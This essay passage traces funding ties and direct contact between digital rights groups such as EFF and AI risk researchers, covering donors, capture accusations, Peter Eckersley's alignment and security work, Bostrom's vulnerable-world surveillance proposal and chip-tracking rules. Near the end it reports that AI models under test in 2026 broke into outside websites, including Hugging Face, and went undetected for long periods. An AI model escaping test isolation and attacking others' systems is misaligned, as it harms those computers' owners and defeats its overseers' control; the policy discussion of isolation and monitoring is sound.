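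For a few months in 2022 the field had a second very large funder, the Future Fund, backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its commitments, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX's bankruptcy managers also pursued money already paid out, including $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. The collapse left AI risk groups more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, although the Future of Life Institute had its own reserves, having received tokens worth about $665 million from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin in 2021.

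### Thiel, the Singularity Institute and Palantir

Thiel also co-founded Palantir, the company behind ICE's ELITE app. Palantir started partly with CIA money and has worked for ICE since 2011 (Brown, 2025). Privacy campaigners now treat it as a leading example of the surveillance industry. In *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign*, written for the ACLU, Feng and Stanley (2026) asked how culpable the company was for abuses in the deportation drive.

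In 2026, EFF called on Palantir to end its contract with ICE. Palantir says ICE uses its ELITE software to find likely addresses for specific people, such as those with final deportation orders. EFF cited sworn testimony from Oregon that agents also used it to decide where to carry out sweeps, with data that included Medicaid records. In its reply to EFF's questions, Palantir (2026) said its founding mission was to protect the United States from terrorism without compromising privacy and civil liberties.

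Thiel paid for early AI risk research and helped to found Palantir, a company that digital rights groups campaign against. His gifts do not show that the Singularity Institute was comfortable with surveillance. Neither the 2007 appeal nor Thiel's own account connects them with Palantir. A biography from SMU, a university in Dallas, says he also sponsored the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Human Rights Foundation, so his support is weak evidence of a group's views on surveillance.

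Thiel may not have wanted what the institute was trying to do. His biography in Cato Unbound's *Peter Thiel* says the institute "promotes the development of artificial intelligence". In a talk transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalled a group that wanted faster progress with a little care, and complained that by 2015 it had drifted towards "something Luddite". But the institute's own appeal in 2007 spoke of both "the opportunity and the risk", and said people would probably create powerful AI within decades, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007).

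Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes a party for perhaps 100 guests at Thiel's San Francisco house to launch the institute's 2007 conference, and calls him an adviser to the institute and a self-described libertarian. In that circle, Thiel's stake in a security contractor evidently did not disqualify him as a donor. The institute was worried about badly designed machines, so its threat model gave it no reason to object either. A digital rights group with the same donor would have faced awkward questions from its members. Bits of Freedom, for instance, takes no money from governments or Big Tech, according to its *Annual report 2025*.

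MIRI now lists Thiel's foundation as a past donor. New Statesman (2025) quoted him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", and *EA as Antichrist* quotes his suggestion that the Antichrist would probably present himself as an effective altruist. He now opposes many people in both communities.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually compare causes by three criteria. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar would bring, which is greatest where others spend little. Multiplying the three gives how much good the extra dollar would do.

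Suppose a donor in 2015 had $1 million to give to either privacy or AI risk. The numbers in the table below are all invented except $550 million, which is close to the real figure for AI safety grants in 2025.

| | Privacy | AI risk in 2015 | AI risk in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly spending so far | $200 million | $10 million | $550 million |
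| Increase from another $1 million | 0.5% | 10% | 0.18% |
| Share of problem solved per 1% increase | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Value of the gift | 0.05 | 2 | 0.036 |

In 2015 AI risk scores 40 times as high as privacy, even though the donor considers privacy five times as tractable. AI risk counts as ten times as important and twenty times as neglected, so in a sense half of its advantage comes from how little funding it had. By 2025 AI risk has received enough extra money that privacy scores slightly higher.

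A donor who decides that AI has become more dangerous can restore the old ranking by doubling its importance figure to 2,000. A litigator would attack that figure because it depends on the probability of an event that has never happened, while the other numbers are at least partly observable. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that people who expected very capable AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He also wanted the organisation to think less about marginal comparisons between causes and more about ambitious projects.

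The rule allows crowded fields. Coefficient spends heavily on malaria, which many governments and charities also fight, because it thinks it can save lives there cheaply. But privacy already had EFF, the ACLU and several foundations when effective altruists began looking for causes, so anyone who wanted to start an unfamiliar field had little reason to choose privacy.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an assessment of surveillance or civil liberties as a cause in its own right, so it never formally rejected them. Its largest programme close to civil liberties was criminal justice reform, which it moved into a separate organisation in 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015) records a conversation about AI. About a year and a half later, in November 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded EFF $199,000. Good Ventures'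 *Electronic Frontier Foundation — AI Scenarios and Social Impacts* says the grant was for AI work under Eckersley. The money therefore supported EFF's work on AI policy, not its campaigns against surveillance.

### Accusations of capture

Critics have accused both communities of serving the companies they ought to watch. The journalist Yasha Levine argued in *The Baffler* in 2018 that EFF concentrated on government spying and went easy on Silicon Valley, which had given it money. For example, EFF received $1 million from Google's $8.5 million settlement of a class action over Buzz, a social network launched in 2010 that exposed some Gmail users' contacts.

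A company pays cy pres money only because somebody sued it, but its lawyers help negotiate the settlement, including the list of charities, and might prefer those that cause the company less trouble. In a later privacy case against Google, critics complained that the company already supported several of the proposed recipients. EPIC objected to that settlement. The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Frank v. Gaos*, and in 2019 the Court sent it back to the lower courts without deciding whether such arrangements were fair.

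EFF's more recent conduct and accounts do not fit the accusation very well. It filed a federal complaint against Google in 2015 over the company's collection of schoolchildren's data. Its Privacy Badger software blocks trackers, and in 2024 began opting users out of Google's new advertising system by default. Companies provided $894,100 of EFF's income in the year to June 2024, but most of that depended on choices by their employees or customers. The remaining $235,800 was less than 1 per cent of its public support. EFF and Google agreed about copyright and protecting websites from lawsuits over what users post, but EFF had been fighting online censorship since before Google existed. Shared interests therefore explain their alliance against SOPA better than bribery does.

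The AI risk groups face a stronger charge of conflict of interest, because their main funders own parts of AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested, as did Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. All four also fund AI safety, directly or through foundations. According to 2025 estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, funders connected to that round account for about $475 million of roughly $550 million in AI safety funding. Some of Coefficient's money comes from other donors, so the investors' own share is smaller.

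Critics say this money encourages AI risk groups to support rules that large companies can afford and smaller competitors cannot. They also say that warnings about godlike machines advertise the companies' products. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy funded AI advisers in congressional offices through a fellowship programme. It quoted critics who feared the advisers would steer Congress towards licensing rules that favoured the leading firms.

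The best reply is that these investors also fund people who are willing to destroy the value of the investors' shares. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, and MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The funder bulletin lists liability laws, speed limits and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. Both men were also funding AI risk work before Anthropic existed, so they probably invested because of their beliefs rather than adopting them to protect an investment.

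That reply addresses motives better than effects, because a sincere funder can still help one kind of organisation grow faster than another. Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. AI companies can use much of this research, since customers prefer a model that does what they ask. MATS alumni are a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. People who hope to work at an AI company, or have friends there, may hesitate to criticise it. EFF has no comparable source of income or jobs in the companies it criticises.

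### The balance in 2026

Funders planned to spend far more on AI safety in 2026. The bulletin's figures, which its compiler describes as often best guesses, include the following:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
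| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Including the smaller funders, the expected total for 2026 is nearly $1.8 billion, though this may count some grants twice. The OpenAI Foundation's arrival makes capture a more pressing concern because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can pay for safety work depends partly on how well the company does.

The foundations behind digital rights work have also put more money into AI. In October 2025 ten of them announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme chaired by Omidyar Network and MacArthur (Omidyar Network 2025). Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) lists the other members as the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. The Kapor Foundation is the charity of Mitch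 Kapor and his wife. Kapor is the EFF founder who bet against Kurzweil.

Humanity AI will spend an average of $100 million a year, which digital rights groups must share with projects on the arts, education and work. Coefficient alone gave about four times that amount to AI safety in 2025, which was about fifteen times what EFF spent in its latest financial year. Privacy may well be the more neglected cause now, at least in funding.

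Hardly anyone funds both communities on a large scale. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has asked some of its reviewers to judge applications by what they would do for freedom or fairness. The reviewers interpret freedom broadly, so this criterion doesn't necessarily favour civil liberties groups. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that the freedom reviewers recommended $352,000 for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of superintelligence. Small donors give to both communities more easily. Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur whose company developed the technology behind Google's AdSense, once gave MIRI $10,000, and his family's foundation gave EFF $65,000 in 2023 and 2024.

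Cryptocurrency, which grew out of the cypherpunks' ideas, has also enriched donors to both sides. Buterin has given MIRI $5.4 million, and the Filecoin Foundation, which promotes a system for storing files without a central company, supports EFF.

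## 2015 to 2020: direct contact between EFF and AI risk researchers

Peter Eckersley joined EFF in 2006 and later became its chief computer scientist. His best-known project was Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites need to encrypt their traffic. EFF gives him much of the credit for the spread of web encryption, which covered about 90 per cent of page visits by 2021. He also helped drive the campaign against SOPA after a call from his friend Aaron Swartz.

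Eckersley was also an effective altruist. He was among the first people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income. He served on the board of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Partnership on AI. Between 2015 and 2018 he took part in all of EFF's main dealings with AI risk researchers.

### What EFF staff told Open Philanthropy

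Open Philanthropy started talking to Eckersley in 2015, when it was working out how to fund research on AI risk, and published notes of the conversations. *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* covers a talk with Nick Beckstead, an Open Philanthropy analyst, that began with EFF's ordinary work. Eckersley thought machine learning could help a surveillance agency reconstruct a person's past. As far as outsiders could tell, the NSA believed it needed a warrant for an analyst to read Americans' email, but not for a computer to collect and store it. The agency might therefore let software search the email and choose which accounts to request warrants for. EFF wanted a court to prohibit this.

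He then considered safeguards for armed drones and found a weakness in most of them. An operator might send a code to shut a drone down, but someone could block the signal by wrapping part of the drone in aluminium foil. Requiring a person to approve every attack would achieve little if that person approved whatever the software suggested, or if the government had seized power in a coup. He also wanted the United States to publish how many armed drones it had and what they attacked. EFF was already using records requests to get information from local police about drones.

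Eckersley ended the talk with technology that might be decades away, including brain emulation, which means running a model of a human brain on a computer. He argued that even a billionaire has to lead other people well to build a successful organisation, while an emulation could spend the same money on copies of itself, all with the same goal. Ten years later, the researchers who warned of AI-enabled coups made a similar argument about soldiers and civil servants. Eckersley also worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a capable person can do. Large companies were developing AI in private, which might leave a small group with too much power. He thought opening up the research might prevent this but could also have drawbacks.

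That August he spoke to Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently moved to Open Philanthropy after running MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* covers security research that advanced AI would need, that might take decades, and that few people were funding yet. Eckersley included hardware among the needs, because ordinary computers contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody had rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. Unless somebody did, AI would run on machines that intruders could take over. He also expected companies to use AI to guard their systems, and warned that attackers might learn to fool it much as a con artist fools a receptionist.

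*A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) records a talk between two EFF technologists and Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and Helen Toner, an analyst there, wanted to know how to support work on policy and strategy for the long-term effects of AI. Much of the talk was about the theft of AI programs. Eckersley and Gillula said that a company's chance of protecting a powerful program depended mostly on how freely the program communicated with the internet. They thought a company would need about ten years to build defences against expert thieves. Gillula, like Hal Finney before him, expected AI to advance through a steady series of software releases, with perhaps one or two years' warning of important developments. If both estimates were right, a company that waited for the warning before building its defences would start at least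 eight years too late.

Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, had become more cautious about openness. He now thought people should share AI programs openly only if they were sure the programs would not evolve by competing with one another, because an aggressive program might then multiply and dominate the rest. This contrasted with EFF's position in the 1990s, when it went to court for the right to publish code. The conversation also covered a kind of constitution for advanced AI, which EFF had some of the expertise to help write. It would set out the rights and duties of the AI's owners, its users and the AI systems themselves.

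At the time, EFF regarded AI safety as "an experimental area", but it was willing to explore some questions under contract. Open Philanthropy made its grant to EFF six months later. It explained in *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) that Eckersley's background in technology policy and advocacy made him a good candidate for the work, and it filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

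### A notebook of AI progress

In June 2017 EFF launched its AI Progress Measurement project with support from Open Philanthropy. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) collected published test scores in an online notebook that other researchers could correct and extend. It covered image recognition, speech, translation, games, reading, school science exams and other subjects. For each ability, it listed one or more tests and graphed the scores of different systems over time, so readers could see how fast machines were approaching human performance.

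In the notebook, Eckersley and Nasser called writing programs from plain-language descriptions "a very unsolved problem". In June 2026, EFF analyst Matthew Guariglia explained to a congressional subcommittee how AI coding tools write a program, check it for errors and correct it until it passes (Guariglia 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*).

EFF wanted the data mainly for policy work, hoping to learn which kinds of AI it should start dealing with legally, politically and technically before they became a problem. Test scores also suited both communities as evidence, because litigators could check them and forecasters could extrapolate from them.

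Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, contributed to the notebook. Eckersley and Nasser thanked several other people who worked on AI risk, including Toner, Evans's colleagues Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord, and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. EFF has not updated the notebook since 2017 and keeps it online as an archive.

### The report on malicious AI

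In February 2017 experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met for a workshop in Oxford. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the results a year later. Of its 26 authors, 11 worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Eckersley was the only one from EFF, but seven of the others had contributed to his notebook, supplied data for it or appeared in its acknowledgements. The report used one of the notebook's graphs to show that image recognition accuracy had risen from about 70 to 98 per cent, above the human score of 95.

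*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or tampers with it, to harm others. It was limited to technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and it left out accidents, races between developers, and systems better than people at everything. Researchers who mostly worked on catastrophic risk had therefore written about human adversaries and near-term dangers. EFF already thought about technology in those terms, which probably made it easier for the organisation to put its name to the report.

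Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into those to digital, physical and political security. Without AI, a criminal who wants to trick people by e-mail has to choose between sending millions of crude messages and researching a few victims to write each of them a convincing one. AI can do the research and the writing, so the criminal can send convincing messages to many more people. In a physical attack, someone might use AI to direct thousands of small drones at once, which no team of human pilots could manage.

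The section on political security in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" came closest to EFF's own work. It said that existing systems could gather data on most citizens, but many authoritarian governments couldn't afford to go through it all. AI would make this cheaper, for example by analysing a network of contacts to find the likely leaders of a protest movement. The paper also predicted convincing fake videos. While it was being written, "deepfakes" that put people's faces into pornography began to spread online.

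They made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
- AI researchers should consider how others might misuse their work, and let this influence what they study and whom they warn.
- The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of dangerous knowledge, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should take part in these discussions.

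AI researchers could borrow a custom from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first, so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also proposed that researchers explore assessing the risks of some AI work before publishing it, and giving access to some systems only under licence. These two proposals were more awkward for EFF, which had spent years defending people's right to publish code and research.

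When EFF released the report, it stated its own view on one subject, arguing that computers were too insecure to be a good platform for high-stakes machine learning. Eckersley had told Muehlhauser something similar in 2015. EFF's short announcement did not discuss the proposals on publication.

### Eckersley's case against a single objective

Eckersley also worked on alignment directly. He presented a poster at a machine learning conference in 2017 and expanded it into *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019). He argued that an AI making serious decisions about people's lives should not have a single fixed objective.

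Most machine learning systems have an objective function, which scores each outcome so that the system can aim for the highest score. The scores rank all outcomes from worst to best. Philosophers have proved that no such ranking can respect certain moral convictions all at once. Eckersley relied on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations of different sizes. The simplest has four conditions, illustrated here with invented scores for how well each person's life goes. A score above zero means the life is worth living.

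1. Start with 1,000 people at 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a million new people at 1. Nobody has lost anything and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse than the start.
2. Compare that result with the same number of people, all at 2. There is now perfect equality, and the total and the average are both higher, so this is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better.
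4. However, 1,000 people with wonderful lives are at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The start is therefore at least as good as the end.

The first three steps imply that the end is better than the start, and the fourth implies that it is not. A ranking can't be circular, so every objective function must violate at least one of the four conditions.

Eckersley argued that having the system learn its goals from people's choices would not avoid the problem, because people who compare one pair of outcomes after another will run into the same conflict, and the system will learn it from them. AI companies later trained chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. A designer could also set an exchange rate between total and average wellbeing, but a rate that seems sensible for today's population might give absurd results for a much larger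 one. Some philosophers give up the fourth condition. Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagreed so much about it.

He proposed building uncertainty into the objective. The system could treat two outcomes as impossible to compare, or be 70 per cent sure that one was better. He proved that when the system treats outcomes as incomparable, it can escape the circle only if at least two of the steps are uncertain. If only the fourth step were uncertain, the other three would still imply that the end was better than the start, which would settle the fourth.

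The proof is sound, but it shows less than an AI risk researcher would want. A system with a fixed objective must violate one of the four convictions, but it need not do anything catastrophic. A system that is uncertain about its objective could still be choosing among several bad ones. Eckersley offered only conjectures about how uncertainty relates to severe unintended consequences.

Another objection is that most AI systems never decide who will exist. Eckersley answered that similar conflicts already arise when a hospital rations treatment, or when courts use software to weigh public safety against years of someone's life in prison. He also applied the argument to rigid bureaucracies, and a litigator could use it against an agency that reduces people to a single score. He was speaking for himself and not for EFF, and his paper's subtitle addressed people who wanted to build AGI. Alignment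 researchers still cite the argument. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), for example, lists him among the critics of modelling what people value as one set of preferences.

### The Partnership on AI and Access Now's exit

Eckersley left EFF in 2018 and became the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, but kept a fellowship at EFF. Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, had founded the Partnership in September 2016 to discuss good practice in AI. EFF and the Future of Humanity Institute joined in 2017. The early board included Amodei of OpenAI and Carol Rose, who ran the ACLU's Massachusetts branch. By October 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020).

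The job let Eckersley work on both communities' subjects. He helped write the Partnership's report on the software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. He also worked on SafeLife, which *About Peter Eckersley* lists among his technical projects. SafeLife is a game in which a learning agent earns points for a task while researchers measure how much else it destroys. AI risk researchers fear that a more powerful system could likewise destroy things its instructions don't mention.

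Access Now joined the Partnership in 2019. In a post about joining, *Artificial intelligence*, it said that ethical principles could be only a first step and that binding rules had to follow. It resigned on 13 October 2020, telling the Partnership's leaders in a letter that it had valued the conversations but saw an ever smaller role for civil society. It added that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult rights groups systematically.

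Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership's approach. It wanted companies and governments to assess AI's effects on human rights and to ban some uses, including face recognition that enables mass surveillance. The members' views differed so much that their joint publications were of little use to a group with such firm positions. Several of the founding companies had sold face recognition, and the Partnership needed their agreement, so it was unlikely to call for a ban. Rights groups and other nonprofits made up more than half of the membership, but that gave them no power over the companies' products.

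In its letter, Access Now complained about the companies, not about AI risk researchers or long-term AI. But by leaving, it also gave up a place where its staff could meet those researchers.

### EFF after Eckersley

Eckersley later became a visiting fellow at OpenAI and co-founded the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit that he said would work on AI and "transformations of capitalism". EFF's obituary described the institute as a collaboration between technology companies, civil society and universities, but that sounds more like the Partnership on AI. He died in September 2022, shortly after being diagnosed with colon cancer.

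The contact between EFF and AI risk researchers depended heavily on Eckersley. Open Philanthropy chose him by name, and he was EFF's only author on the malicious use report. But Gillula also took part in the talks, and Yomna Nasser built the notebook with Eckersley. Outside money also helped, since EFF was treating AI safety as an experiment. Work on the notebook, EFF's largest project of this kind, seems to have stopped before Eckersley left.

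In December 2026, EFF's main page on AI mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. Its recent work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, deals mainly with surveillance, secrecy and computer security. Guariglia told Congress that AI made it cheaper to find flaws in software, so the government should help fix them and stop saving them for spying.

In 2026, AI models being tested broke into outside websites, including Hugging Face, where researchers share AI models. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) noted that "doomsday AI scenarios" were dominating the news and urged legislators to focus on "immediate, demonstrated risks". It said companies should isolate the systems they test and watch them more closely. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions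 and for failing to detect most of the break-ins until long afterwards.

EFF therefore kept the part of Eckersley's work that fitted its own threat model. In 2016 he and Gillula had advised limiting an AI program's access to the internet to protect it from thieves. Ten years later their former colleagues wanted stronger isolation because AI models had got out and attacked other people's computers. The remedy is much the same, and AI risk researchers would support it, but they would also ask why the models carried out the attacks.

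A rights group could take a position on long-term risk without someone like Eckersley. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that monitors automated decisions, published *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* in September 2025. The group said it took long-term risks seriously but objected to making AGI the sole focus when existing models already needed urgent regulation.

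## 2019 to 2026: proposals to prevent catastrophe by monitoring people, chips and models

Peter Eckersley was one of the people who commented on Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about whether some future invention could make mass surveillance necessary. Until then, the two communities had mostly differed over which dangers deserved attention. The paper started a more direct conflict, because people were now proposing as safeguards some of the things that digital rights groups exist to resist. Later proposals to track AI chips and restrict the release of AI models continued that conflict.

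### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or bring mixed results, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far only through luck.

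Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough. Governments might have closed every physics department, but other people would have rediscovered the secret. Some of them would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments would then have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informants and raided homes.

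The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom set the bar below extinction because disasters of this size could already justify drastic precautions. The default condition has three features:

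- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

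| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first will survive |
| 2b | Many people each do a little harm, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | People use a technology without knowing its danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

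He then looks for ways to make such a world safe. Stopping all technological development would be close to a catastrophe in itself. Slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones would help, but might only buy time. Making people kinder would do surprisingly little to reduce the risk of easy destruction. Suppose 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is somewhere from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers to 5,000 helps only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but Bostrom himself estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

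The remaining options are preventive policing, to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack, and global governance, to restrain states. Some dangers would require both. Bostrom writes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, citing their right to privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community".

### The freedom tag

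To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. He says in a note that the name is deliberately Orwellian. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

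The cypherpunks had expected encryption to stop any government from reading private messages. The tag would bypass encryption by recording everything its wearer typed and read.

Bostrom did not recommend building this system. An effective altruist who read a draft accepted that Bostrom clearly meant the passage as an extreme hypothetical, but still urged him to reconsider it. Bostrom considered it an open question whether the world was vulnerable, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was not. He concluded that the possibility was a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but declined to judge whether the reasons against doing so were stronger. He also made narrower, practical suggestions, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff.

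He also argued that governments might have to build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Building one might take many years, whereas a blogger could turn a newly published discovery into instructions for mass destruction within a week.

Julian Sanchez, a privacy scholar, had objected to this kind of plan in 2013, and Bostrom quotes him. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for years, the cameras would be hard to remove and would give enormous power to anyone who later chose to misuse them. Bostrom replied that designers could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used the system, and could show each official only the information needed. He also argued that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic, and that some extra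 risk of tyranny might be worth accepting to prevent devastation.

The second reply is the weakest, because a government that panics may loosen the rules of a careful system. After September 2001, the NSA monitored communications without warrants, despite a law Congress had passed in 1978 to regulate such monitoring.

False alarms are another problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group that nothing could deter, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 8 million, or 1,000 for every real attacker. Freedom officers could clear most of them with a few questions. But Bostrom also predicts that after the loss of several cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Some critics add that heavy surveillance could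 radicalise people and create more attackers.

Freedom tags would also do little about the danger that worried AI risk researchers most. Bostrom classed a race to build superintelligence as a problem of powerful actors' incentives, because a leading developer might launch an unsafe system for fear of losing to a more reckless rival. Since such developers are few and easy to find, researchers who wanted to restrain them had more reason to monitor their hardware than to monitor the whole population.

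### Registering and locating chips

Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking or restricting the chips and data centres needed to train and run it. Advanced chips suit this approach because few companies make them and a frontier model needs thousands. Most proposals combine three measures:

| Measure | How it would work | Data collected |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Makers and owners report each advanced chip and every resale | Serial number, owner, declared location |
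| Customer identification | Cloud providers check who is renting large amounts of computing power | Name, address, ultimate owner, payment details, amount used |
| Location verification | An inspection or a signal confirms roughly where a chip is | Chip's identity, time, approximate place |

Location checks by "ping" rely on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 km away. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shanghai, 3,800 km away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so the method is hard to fool unless the smuggler extracts the key. However, it is too imprecise to distinguish Singapore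 from southern Malaysia.

That imprecision protects privacy, and a ping also reveals nothing about what the chip is computing. Checking how people use chips is harder. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in training, a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the model. Inspectors would sample chips and test whether the fingerprints matched the developer's account of the training run.

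Fewer such techniques work for customer identification, because its purpose is to learn who the customer is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A newer rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires data centres with advanced chips to get a licence before providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop people from using remote access to get round limits on shipping chips. To comply, an operator presumably has to find out who ultimately owns its customers.

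Rules that cover only users of very large amounts of computing power pose little threat to a dissident who rents a small server, and tracking chips is far less intrusive than putting a camera around everyone's neck. But the rules would be hard to keep narrow, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Regulators who want to catch every dangerous model would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Otherwise, chip controls would gradually stop working.

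### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people smuggling AI chips to China, a goal with much more support in Washington than preventing extinction. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

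The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable mechanisms, including on-site audits, certificates from a US company that controls the chips, and pings from a trusted server. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December.

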